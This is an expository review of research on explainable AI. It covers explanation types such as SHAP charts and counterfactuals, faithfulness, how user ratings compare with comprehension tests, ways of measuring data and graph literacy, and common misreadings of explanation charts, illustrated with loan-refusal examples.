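# Data literacy and how users judge the effectiveness of AI explanations

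## What AI explanations are and how their effectiveness is measured

An AI explanation is information given to a user about why an AI system produced an output or how the system works in general. Banks, employers and hospitals rely on models too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and the people who act on the outputs or are affected by them often want to know the reasons behind them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests ways to provide explanations.

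Many AI explanations are visual. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies with users and found that the explanation was wholly or partly visual in 72 of them. Users must be able to read a chart to benefit from it, so researchers have become interested in data literacy, the ability to read, interpret, question and communicate data in context. Whether more literate users benefit more from explanations depends on how benefit is measured, because a user can like an explanation and still misread it.

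### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant scores 31, so the bank turns her down. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

A feature importance explanation gives each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to the result. On a loan applicant's chart, a long bar might point left for late payments, a shorter bar might point left for existing loans, and another might point right for steady employment. SHAP and LIME, two methods that appear in many studies, both produce such charts.

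A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Hers might read, "If you had paid 95% of your bills on time instead of 80%, you would have scored 50."

The bank could also publish the model's criteria in a general statement that is the same for every applicant, such as "payment history counts most, then existing debt, then income". Or it could send her a written explanation in ordinary language, such as "Your score was low mainly because you paid several bills late last year." An employee, a template or a language model could produce that sentence. It gives the same kind of information as a feature importance chart, without the numbers, but a written explanation can just as easily give a counterfactual or the model's criteria.

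Her chart and counterfactual are local explanations because they concern one decision, while the criteria are a global explanation because they concern the whole model. A feature importance chart can be either, depending on whether its bars describe one applicant or all of them. The two charts can differ, since late payments might account for most of her refusal even if existing debt matters more across all the bank's customers. Most of the research uses local explanations. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 69 used only local explanations, four used only global ones and nine used both. Feature importance appeared in 58 and counterfactuals in eight.

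Even two local explanations of the same decision give a reader different information. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) shows this for a case similar to the one above, a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. It uses feature importance, a counterfactual and what-if curves, which plot how one applicant's score would change if a single input changed and the others stayed the same. The table lists what a reader can correctly infer from each explanation alone.

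| Question about one applicant | Feature importance | Counterfactual | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on this score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of an input help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would bring the score to 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

The "No" in the third row under feature importance surprises many people. A bar pointing left means the applicant's current number of loans hurt her score, but it doesn't show whether more loans or fewer would help.

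### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Explanations in any of these forms can be wrong. An explanation is faithful (also called "correct") when it reflects what actually drove the model's output. Most methods approximate a finished model from the outside, so they capture only part of how it works, and two methods can disagree about the same decision. Researchers can test faithfulness in ways that a loan applicant cannot. They can alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they built the data themselves and know which part matters, they can also measure how well the explanation matches that part.

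An explanation can sound right but misrepresent how a model reached its decision. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) trained a loan model on five inputs: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. The model favoured men. They found a man and a woman in the data who matched on everything except sex but got opposite recommendations. A faithful explanation of this difference has to show sex as a factor. Most readers would find an explanation based on occupation and working hours more reasonable, but it would be false.

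Written explanations are especially prone to this because fluent text is easy to produce, even when it is a poor guide to the model's behavior. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a test for them. If a model's explanation for a refusal is "nobody with three late payments qualifies", a reader can predict that it will also refuse the next applicant with three late payments. The explanation's precision is the share of such predictions that match the model's real answers.

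Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much an explanation's faithfulness matters to the person reading it in an experiment with 200 people. Participants saw a jagged line with a coloured overlay marking the stretch that supposedly decided the AI's classification, and had to predict whether the AI would put the line in class A or class B. A peak in the decisive stretch meant A and a valley meant B, but participants weren't told this rule. Because the researchers had simulated both the lines and the AI, they knew exactly where the overlay belonged and could shift it away from there by a set amount. Each participant did 20 practice rounds with feedback and 20 test rounds without.

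With a fully correct overlay, participants predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions on average. The average was 62.5% when 85% of the overlay was in the right place, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Random guessing would give 50%. The difference between 69.0% and 62.5% could be due to chance. So faithfulness matters, at least until the explanation is bad enough to be useless. Even with fully correct overlays, some participants stayed near 50% while others did very well. Baer and colleagues could not explain the difference.

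### Asking users and testing them

Researchers judge an explanation's effect on users in two broad ways. They can ask users what they think of it, which measures perceived effectiveness, or check what users can work out from it, which measures objective understanding.

Perceived effectiveness is how useful, clear, informative or trustworthy users say an explanation is. Researchers usually measure it with statements or questions that users answer on a rating scale. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with "this explanation is easy to understand" and "this explanation is sufficiently detailed". Kaufman and colleagues asked "How well did you understand the way this model makes decisions?" and had participants rate from 1 to 6 how much they would trust the model with a loan decision for themselves and for others. In *Human-Centered Explainability in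 Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) collected items from 100 articles, including "I was satisfied with the explanations" and "The explanations were helpful for me."

Some questionnaires recur across studies. Baer and colleagues took five items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The scale is popular, but they point out that it has had no psychometric validation, which is statistical work to confirm that the items measure what they should. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) instead uses three validated subscales from a questionnaire on trust in automation.

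Ratings on these items tend to rise and fall together, even though the items sound as if they capture different things. In Baer and colleagues' data, the five ratings correlated with one another at between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, got a similar result when 410 human resources managers in Germany rated a dashboard that ranks job applicants. The managers' ratings of its trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility and usefulness, and of how well they could act on it, were consistent enough to combine into a single score. Users may be giving the same overall judgment on each item.

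Trust needs to be treated separately from other measures because more trust is not always better. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, people who better understood a biased loan model tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), which seems like the right reaction.

Objective understanding is how many questions about the explanation or the model users answer correctly. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) sorts these questions into three types. Fact questions test whether users remember specific terms, prediction questions test whether they can anticipate what the system will do, and articulation questions test whether they can explain it in their own words. Many studies also test whether users can read the explanation in front of them. Kaufman and colleagues showed people a chart and asked "Will this model approve the loan for this person?" and "What feature has the most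 predictive power for this decision?" Kalff and Simbeck gave the managers in their study five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", and had them answer yes, no or "you can't tell".

As the table above shows, every explanation leaves some questions open, and a user who cannot identify them has not fully understood the explanation. Xuan and colleagues therefore included the option "cannot tell from this explanation" and made it the right answer to six of their ten questions.

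Quizzes also have weaknesses. With multiple choice, people can guess, or recognise an answer they could never have produced. Kalff and Simbeck's quiz had five statements with three options each, so random guessing would get 1.67 right on average. The actual averages across all their groups and dashboards ranged from 1.98 to 3.35, and small differences between scores in that range call for some caution.

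Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same person. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct overlays, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI had used, 12 named the right one, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. The 11 who didn't name the right one may have learned to use the overlay without grasping the pattern, or they may have been unable to put it into words.

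The word "understanding" is also ambiguous. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. The refused applicant might read every bar on her chart correctly and still not know how the bank's model would treat another applicant.

### Which measure studies use

Ratings are far more common. Zhang and colleagues counted 126 measurements of explanation quality in their 100 articles and grouped them into six categories, five of which rely mainly on self-report. The largest category covers users' experience, and its most common measures are usefulness (14 measurements) and satisfaction (10). The sixth consists of logged behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, which indicates attention more than comprehension. Simulatability, the ability to reproduce the system's reasoning, appeared twice, and the sample item for it is also a self-rating: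 "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation." The review concentrates on measures of the explanation itself, so it probably undercounts tests of whether users understood the underlying model.

The healthcare review supports the same conclusion and does not have that limitation. Thirty-three of its 82 studies examined understanding in some form. Seventeen relied on self-reports alone, and only two used questionnaires that tested what users had understood about the system.

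Users' ratings of AI explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their understanding. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they did on the quiz was 0.33, so either score accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other. In Baer and colleagues' study, no rating had an average correlation with prediction accuracy above 0.24. In the two groups with the least faithful overlays, people predicted barely better than chance, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

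Relying on ratings alone can change a study's conclusion. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares explanations that users could act on, placebo-like explanations with little content, and no explanation. Actionable explanations significantly improved users' performance, although a comparison with the no-explanation group was not significant. Users' ratings did not differ significantly. A researcher who collected only ratings might have concluded that the placebo-like explanations were as good as the actionable ones.

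### What it would mean for literacy to matter

The remaining questions are whether data literacy changes how effective explanations seem to users and whether it changes what users understand. The answers may differ, since data-literate users could find an explanation more effective than other users do but learn no more from it.

Both questions are about moderation, where the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. Suppose users rate the bank's loan tool out of 5, once without an explanation and once with one.

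| Average rating | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less literate users | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| More literate users | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

The moderation effect is the difference between the gains, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points. In a statistical model the same numbers look like this, where E is 1 if the user saw an explanation and L is 1 if the user is more literate (each is 0 otherwise):

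rating = 3.0 + 0.2E + 0.4L + 0.3(E × L)

The last term is the moderation. The 0.4 is how much higher literate users' ratings are before anyone sees an explanation. If their rating had risen only from 3.4 to 3.6, they would still have given higher ratings throughout, but there would be no moderation. A study that shows everyone an explanation cannot distinguish moderation from this initial difference, because it has no ratings made without an explanation. The same arithmetic works for quiz scores.

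Showing moderation requires testing whether the gains in different groups differ, not just whether each gain is statistically significant. Kalff and Simbeck divided their managers by AI literacy (general knowledge of what AI systems do, how they work and where they fail) and tested for a gain within each group. The low group had 91 managers and the medium group had 185. A gain of the same size is harder to detect in a smaller group, so a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another is weak evidence that the gains differ.

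## What data literacy means and how it is tested

Researchers have to decide who counts as data literate before they can test whether AI explanations help those users more. Definitions of data literacy range from reading simple statistics to running a whole investigation, and common tests cover only parts of that range.

### Definitions of data literacy

Many of the people who first defined data literacy wanted to teach it. *Strategies and Best Practices for Data Literacy Education* (Ridsdale, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the ability to "collect, manage, evaluate, and apply data" critically, and divides it into 23 competencies and 64 tasks. Some competencies, such as preserving and citing data, matter more to a librarian than to someone reading a chart.

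In *Creating an Understanding of Data Literacy for a Data-driven Society*, Wolff, Gooch and colleagues (2016) noticed that earlier definitions were each written for a particular setting. One definition for teachers, for instance, centred on turning data into decisions about what to do next. Wolff and colleagues listed the abilities in nine definitions of data literacy and four of statistical literacy, then merged abilities with the same meaning until 23 remained. Their own definition treats data literacy as a form of inquiry, in which people use data sets of any size to investigate real-world questions, with attention to ethics. An inquiry starts with a problem and moves through planning, data collection and analysis to a conclusion, which may raise new questions.

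D'Ignazio and Bhargava's *Approaches to Building Big Data Literacy* defines data literacy more briefly, as the ability to read, work with, analyze and argue with data. Reading data means understanding what it is and which aspects of the world it represents. Working with data includes creating, acquiring, cleaning and managing it, while analyzing it includes operations such as sorting and comparing. Arguing with data means using it to support a message for a particular audience.

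These definitions have a common core. *Data Literacy*, a Statistics Canada report by Bonikowska, Sanmartin and Frenette (2019), compared five lists of competencies. All five included finding data, manipulating it, judging its quality, doing basic analysis and interpreting the results.

The definitions differ on how much someone who only reads data needs to know. A refused loan applicant can read the bank's chart without collecting or cleaning data. Wolff and colleagues allow for this by describing four roles. Readers interpret data that others present to them, communicators tell stories with data, makers use it to solve problems such as local air pollution, and scientists combine technical skill with knowledge of a field. Even so, they argue that readers need a working knowledge of how people produce data, because a badly chosen sample or a slanted chart can distort a conclusion. Bonikowska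 and colleagues set a lower minimum, which is to understand simple statistics, make further calculations with them and use them in decisions.

Definitions also differ on whether technical skill is enough. Only one of the definitions that Wolff and colleagues reviewed mentioned the ethics of using data, and only two of the five lists in the Statistics Canada comparison included critical thinking. D'Ignazio and Bhargava came to consider their own four-part definition too narrow now that organisations collect data about people and analyse it with algorithms. They added three abilities: noticing when someone is passively collecting data about you, understanding how algorithms find patterns in large data sets, and weighing the ethical impact of decisions based on data. They point out that data scientists may be very good at the first two but lack the knowledge of context that the third requires.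 A debt adviser who has seen what happens to people after a bank refuses them credit could be more data-literate in this third respect than the analyst who built the bank's model.

Most definitions describe what one person can do. D'Ignazio and Bhargava (2020), in *Data visualization literacy*, argue that data literacy is also a social practice, which people learn and use together. One of their examples is a mural about an urban gardening programme. Seventeen young people picked out facts and quotations from a handout of the programme's data and sketched ways to show them in the mural. Testing each person alone would measure little of what the group could do. Matthews (2016), in *Data literacy conceptions, community capabilities*, likewise describes data literacy as a capability of communities. School of Data's *Research Results Part 1* quotes a broader definition from the Data-Pop Alliance,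 "the desire and ability to constructively engage in society through or about data".

The social view matters for AI explanations because a refused applicant may well take her chart to a friend or an adviser. Literacy tests measure people working alone. This suits experiments in which participants also read explanations alone, but the tests may underestimate how well people manage with help in ordinary life.

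### Related abilities

Several narrower abilities overlap with data literacy. The table shows what each could do for the refused applicant.

| Ability | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| Numeracy | Working out that paying 95% of 40 bills on time means paying two late |
| Graph literacy | Seeing which bar is longest and how many points it stands for |
| Visualization literacy | Making sense of an unfamiliar kind of chart, or noticing that a cut-off axis exaggerates a difference |
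| AI literacy | Knowing that the model learned from past customers and can be wrong about her |
| Data literacy | Asking whose records the bank used and whether its data about her is accurate |

A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. An accountant may be highly numerate but unable to read a scatterplot. A patient who follows the bar charts in a hospital leaflet may not understand a treemap, which divides a rectangle into smaller ones sized by quantity. A weather forecaster may read complicated maps all day but know nothing about how a loan model learns. An engineer who builds such models may never ask whether the training records leave out people who had no bank account.

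The distinction between graph literacy and visualization literacy comes largely from the history of the tests. Health researchers test graph literacy with common charts about diseases and treatments, while visualization researchers test visualization literacy with a wider variety of charts and topics.

Housten, Lowenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy*, showed that people who read text adequately can still have trouble reading graphs. They gave 187 adults in the Houston area a common health literacy test, in which people choose the words missing from written passages, and a graph literacy test with 13 questions. Of the 134 people with "adequate" health literacy, 53 (40%) got six or fewer of the graph questions right.

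Studies of AI explanations rarely measure data literacy as a whole. They usually measure one narrower ability, and some rely on people's ratings of themselves. A study's finding about "literate" users therefore applies only to the ability it measured, and is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it used.

| Measure | Ability | Items | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Literacy Scale | Graph literacy | 13 | Test |
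| Short Graph Literacy Scale | Graph literacy | 4 | Test |
| Subjective Graph Literacy scale | Graph literacy | 10 | Self-rating |
| VLAT | Visualization literacy | 53 | Test |
| Mini-VLAT | Visualization literacy | 12 | Test |
| CALVI | Critical reading of misleading charts | 15 trick items, mixed with ordinary ones | Test |
| Berlin Numeracy Test with three items by Schwartz and colleagues | Numeracy | 7 | Test |
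| Subjective Numeracy Scale | Numeracy | 8 | Self-rating |
| SNAIL | AI literacy | 31 | Self-rating |
| Data Literacy Self-Efficacy Scale | Data literacy | 29 | Self-rating |

### Three levels of graph reading

The 13 questions in Housten and colleagues' study came from the Graph Literacy Scale, which divides graph reading into three levels. Reading the data means finding a specific value. One line graph in the test shows how common an invented disease called Adeolitis was over several years, and a question at this level is "Approximately what percentage of people had Adeolitis in the year 2000?" Reading between the data means finding a relationship, such as the period in which the percentage rose faster. Reading beyond the data means inferring something the graph doesn't show, such as the likely percentage in 2010.

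The same levels apply to other charts. *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* describes two questions about a pie chart of cancer deaths. To answer the first, people have to recognise that the lung cancer slice is a quarter of the pie and convert that to a percentage. The second is at the next level because they have to add up the slices for three diseases.

Each level is harder than the one before. Housten and colleagues' participants averaged 65% on reading the data (2.6 out of 4), 40% on reading between the data (1.6 out of 4) and 34% on reading beyond it (1.7 out of 5). People who did well at the first level tended to do well at the second (a correlation of 0.73), but scores at the third level correlated less strongly with the other two (0.50 and 0.44). Someone with a middling total may therefore read values accurately but infer little from them.

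The test's questions on reading beyond the data are also the ones that fit AI explanations least well. Extending the Adeolitis line to 2010 is a reasonable inference. But the loan applicant would be wrong to go from "my loans hurt my score" to "fewer loans would raise it", because the feature importance chart doesn't show what a change would do. Someone who is good at extrapolating a trend may not recognise when a chart gives no basis for an inference.

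### What a shorter test costs

The full scale takes about ten minutes, which *Misleading graphs in context* describes as too long for some studies. Many researchers instead use the four-item short form, which is less reliable.

Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of reliability, estimates how consistently a test's items rank the same people. A value near 1 means the items agree closely, and many researchers look for at least 0.7. Housten and colleagues report an alpha of 0.79 for the full Graph Literacy Scale. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, the scale's short form had an alpha of only 0.33, while a seven-item numeracy test reached 0.69.

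Alpha depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

An alpha of 0.79 with 13 items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.22. Four items with that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.54, so the test's shorter length explains much but not all of the drop. The short form's items also cover different skills, and people who are good at one may be poor at another.

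Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of alpha. Suppose graph literacy and understanding of an explanation have a true correlation of 0.5, and researchers measure understanding perfectly. With the full scale, they would expect to see a correlation of about 0.44. With the short form at an alpha of 0.33, they would expect about 0.29, and they would need roughly 93 participants instead of 38 for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small study that uses the short form and finds no effect of graph literacy may have measured graph literacy too unreliably to detect one.

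Researchers often add to the problem by dividing people into "high" and "low" groups. The Graph Literacy Scale has no established cut-off, so Housten and colleagues split their sample at its median score of 6. *Graph literacy matters* also splits its sample at the median, using the short form, which has only five possible scores, from 0 to 4. The label depends on who else took part, so someone with "low" graph literacy in a sample of doctors might be "high" in a sample of the general public. The cut-off also changes results. When Housten and colleagues counted only the bottom quarter of their sample as low, the number of people with adequate health literacy but low graph literacy fell from 53 to 24.

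### Tests with a wider range of charts

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart, from line charts to treemaps. Test-takers perform tasks such as retrieving a value, finding the highest point or comparing two categories. On a line chart of oil prices, for example, they read off the price in a given month.

Mini-VLAT is a timed, 12-question version of VLAT. Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?* that its scores correlate with those of the full test at 0.75. This correlation is strong, but the two sets of scores share only about 56% of their variation, so some people will fall into different groups depending on which version they take.

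Both tests use charts that present their data fairly. CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations, by contrast covers charts with design flaws that could mislead, such as inverted axes and badly chosen colour scales. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (Cutler, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of its items, a pair of US maps that compare the number of windy days in summer and winter. In winter most of the country seems to have the same number, but only because the colour scale puts very different values into one category. A careful reader should conclude that the map can't support a comparison. CALVI mixes 15 trick questions like this one with ordinary questions, so that people can't assume every chart is flawed.

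CALVI therefore comes closer than VLAT to testing the critical side of data literacy, but it only tests whether people notice flaws in a chart's design. A feature importance chart can have no design flaws and still misrepresent the model, and skill with charts would not reveal that.

### Tested and self-rated literacy

Testing people takes time, and Housten and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to answer maths questions and more willing to rate themselves. The Subjective Numeracy Scale contains no maths. Four of its eight items measure how good people think they are with numbers, and the other four measure whether they prefer numbers to words. A person can prefer numbers without being good at them, and in Housten and colleagues' data the two halves correlated at only 0.47.

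Self-ratings give some information about ability. Housten and colleagues cite correlations of 0.63 to 0.68 between the Subjective Numeracy Scale and tests of numeracy. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* reports alphas from 0.70 to 0.89 for the ten-item Subjective Graph Literacy scale in highly educated samples, along with moderate correlations with graph literacy tests. Those alphas are much higher than the short form's 0.33, but they show only that people rate themselves consistently, which they can do even if they overestimate their ability on every item.

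AI literacy scales also often rely on self-ratings. In SNAIL, a questionnaire for people who aren't AI experts, respondents rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. For one item, they rate how strongly they agree that they can describe how developers train and test machine learning models, but they don't have to give the description.

Bonikowska and colleagues found that most of the available tools for assessing data literacy in the broad sense are also self-ratings. In one, people choose the statement that fits them best, with options ranging from planning an analysis "with guidance" to teaching others how to do it. A quiz by the software company Qlik includes the question "How often do you feel overwhelmed with data?", which measures a feeling more than a skill. Kim, Hong and Yoon (2025) validated their scale more carefully in *University students’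 self-assessment of data literacy*. They gave the Data Literacy Self-Efficacy Scale to 1,816 students and found that its 29 items fell into eight distinct groups. However, self-efficacy is confidence in one's own ability, so even a well-validated self-efficacy scale doesn't show whether that confidence is justified.

Some data literacy tests have right and wrong answers, but each tends to suit one profession. Bonikowska and colleagues describe a study for the US Department of Education in which interviewers gave teachers tables and graphs about imaginary students. The teachers had to find the relevant figures, make simple calculations and explain how they got their answers. This is much closer to what the definitions describe than a chart-reading quiz is, but interviews are expensive and these questions would mean little to a loan applicant. Cui reviewed existing assessments and concluded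 that the field is still emerging and needs better tools.

The difference between tested and self-rated literacy matters most when researchers also use ratings to measure an explanation's effectiveness. If two people understand a chart equally well but one habitually gives higher ratings, that person will report more AI literacy and also rate the explanation as clearer. A study with enough people like them would find that self-rated AI literacy correlates with perceived effectiveness even if ability had no influence. Testing literacy largely removes this problem, as does measuring effectiveness with a test such as a comprehension quiz.

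### Skills that the tests miss

Even a good test of chart reading covers only part of what people do with charts. Every question in VLAT and Mini-VLAT directs the reader to a particular value or comparison, but outside a test, people usually have to decide for themselves what is worth noticing.

Ambati and colleagues examined whether Mini-VLAT scores carry over to that situation. Eighty people took the test and each looked at 16 charts from a set of 40, most of which came from news outlets and public bodies. They wrote down what they understood from each chart, with no question to guide them. Two researchers then compared each answer with the message the chart's designer meant to convey, and rated the match as complete, general, partial or absent. A complete match included the specific figures or patterns behind the message, while a general match captured only the gist.

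Mini-VLAT scores did not predict the match (p = 0.58). Complete matches were actually most common in the lowest-scoring group.

| Mini-VLAT score | Complete match | General match | Complete or general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 32.9% | 42.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 to 9 | 20.3% | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| 10 to 11 | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.5% |

Differences between individuals that were unrelated to their scores mattered far more, as did differences between charts. Subject knowledge seems to be one reason. A participant with a score of 7 could not make sense of a chart because they didn't know what "banking penetration" meant, and one with a score of 10 struggled with a chart about architecture. The same could easily happen with an AI explanation that has bar labels such as "revolving utilisation".

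The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval that runs from a modest negative effect to a positive one in which someone scoring 11 would have nearly three times the odds of a closer match as someone scoring 3. Ambati and colleagues caution that the full VLAT might reveal a relationship that the short, timed version missed, and that their groups were unequal in size. Agreement with the designer is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reader may notice something true that the designer didn't intend to emphasise. The study gives good reason not to treat a Mini-VLAT score as a measure of overall comprehension, but it doesn't establish that chart-reading skill is irrelevant.

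Cutler and colleagues built two tests without multiple-choice questions. In the critique test, people talked aloud about three flawed charts, including a line chart that projected the growth of apple varieties far into the future from little evidence. In the sketching test, they drew charts for five small data sets. The researchers graded critiques more on their reasoning than on their verdicts. Some people disliked the 3D effect on a treemap and others defended it as attractive and easy to label, but either view could earn a good grade.

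In one study, 42 crowdworkers, 21 students who had taken a visualization course and 17 visualization researchers took a critique test, a sketching test, Mini-VLAT and CALVI's trick questions. Most people scored above 80% on Mini-VLAT, and scores did not differ significantly between any of the groups. CALVI distinguished the researchers from the crowdworkers, the critique test distinguished the researchers from both other groups, and the sketching test distinguished all three groups from one another.

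Scores on critique, sketching and CALVI correlated with one another at 0.52 to 0.59, but with Mini-VLAT at only 0.30 to 0.39, perhaps partly because so many people scored near the top of Mini-VLAT that there was little variation to correlate with the other scores. That ceiling doesn't appear in every sample, since Ambati and colleagues' participants scored between 3 and 11 out of 12.

The critique test is the more relevant of the two for AI explanations, because users have to judge charts but seldom have to draw them. Crowdworkers often fell back on rules from school, such as that every chart needs a legend, even when the lines were already labeled. Many low scorers formed an immediate opinion and then looked for reasons to support it. A multiple-choice test would not reveal either habit. However, a typical session with all four tests took about an hour, and someone had to grade the answers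 by hand.

Existing tests also tend to use static charts, whereas some AI explanations let users change an input and see how the score changes. In *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy*, Molina León, Valentim and colleagues (2026) divide the use of interactive charts into nine abilities, which they call literacies. They group these by whether a person is forming a goal, carrying it out or evaluating the result, and by whether the activity concerns a single control, a task or a whole analysis. They checked the model against existing systems and observed nine people using some of them, but left developing a test to future research.

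If the bank gave its refused applicant a slider for late payments, she would have to notice that she could move it, think of something worth trying and interpret what happened to her score. She could fail at either of the first two steps and still answer every question on a static test correctly. Molina León and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most participants never discovered that the charts were interactive.

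## How people read an explanation chart and where they go wrong

Drawing a sound conclusion from an explanation chart takes several steps, which call for different skills. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into perception, comprehension and interpretation. Readers pick out the marks on the page, make sense of them using what they know about charts, and connect them to the model using what they know about the subject, the data and the explanation method. The table splits comprehension and interpretation further because a reader can succeed at one part of either and fail at another.

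| Step | What the reader does | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Tells the bars, colours and labels apart | Eyesight and attention |
| Decoding | Turns each bar into a number with a plus or minus sign | Graph or visualization literacy |
| Combining | Compares the numbers and adds them up | Numeracy |
| Linking | Treats the numbers as facts about the model, not about the world | AI literacy and subject knowledge |
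| Judging limits | Recognises the questions that the chart leaves open | The critical side of data literacy |

Problems with reading an explanation chart can start with eyesight. Labarta and colleagues tested 455 people on heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model's classification. Participants with visual impairments did about as well as the others but were less confident. A palette designed for people with colour vision deficiency didn't close that gap in confidence and sometimes widened it. Good eyesight was not enough to read the heatmaps well, since accuracy across all participants averaged 51%, while their confidence averaged 73%.

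### A worked example

A SHAP chart breaks one prediction down into a base value and a contribution from each feature:

prediction = base value + sum of the contributions

The base value is usually the model's average prediction, so the contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The average score is 0.30. For one applicant, income contributes +0.20, debt −0.15 and job tenure +0.05:

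0.30 + 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40

The lender refuses the applicant even though her score is above average. A reader who mistakes the base value for the pass mark would find this baffling.

How she reads the chart depends on how the lender draws it. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the bars lead from the average prediction to the applicant's own, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains. Bars that extend to the right raise the score. A force plot shows the same numbers as sections of a single bar, with red for those that raise the score and blue for those that lower it. However, the red sections are on the left and the blue ones on the right, so someone who has learned from waterfall plots that right means higher could read a force plot backwards. The colours may also mislead her, because red marks what helped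 her and many people associate red with bad news. The terms vary too, and *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* notes that some charts have a "base value" and others a "bias value".

Once she has the numbers, she can rank the features. Income matters most because its contribution is furthest from zero. But this ranking partly depends on choices that the chart doesn't show. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that common ways of preparing data, such as grouping ages into bands, can change how important a feature appears. They warn that someone could use this to hide discrimination.

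She might also ask how much income and debt contribute together. The answer is 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05, but a reader who overlooks the minus sign would get 0.35. The correct sum still doesn't show whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues describe methods like SHAP as additive approximations to nonlinear models. If the model rewards a high income only when debt is low, SHAP has to divide that joint effect between the two bars, and the chart doesn't show that it has done so.

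### Why the chart can't show what a higher income would do

The applicant's most practical question may be whether a higher income would raise her score. As with the number of loans in the earlier example, the chart can't show this.

The reason lies in how SHAP calculates the bar. Measuring her income's contribution requires an estimate of what the model would predict without it. *VARSHAP* (2025) explains that SHAP-based methods typically imitate a missing feature by sampling values for it from the whole data set. The bar therefore compares her income with other people's incomes, not with a slightly higher income of her own.

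Suppose applicants have one of five incomes, all equally common, and she earns 40,000. The table shows the score she would get at each income under three possible models, with her debt and job tenure unchanged. To keep the arithmetic simple, income has the same effect within each model whatever the applicant's debt and tenure.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
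| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 (hers) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In every model her score is 0.40 and the average score over the five incomes is 0.20, so income contributes +0.20. The three models can produce the same chart, but raising her income to 50,000 would increase her score under model A, leave it unchanged under model B and reduce it under model C.

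*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the contributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each. When the class of possible models is flexible enough, any contribution for a feature can occur with any pattern in how the prediction responds to small changes in that feature. Someone who relies on the contribution alone therefore can't do better than random guessing at telling these patterns apart.

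The theorem doesn't imply that people usually guess wrong. Lenders' models probably tend to reward higher incomes, and an applicant may know that. But she doesn't learn it from the chart, and outside knowledge helps less with features whose effects are harder to guess, such as the number of credit cards she has.

### Reading more into an explanation than it states

People often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read explanations from an imaginary home health system that predicts whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease.

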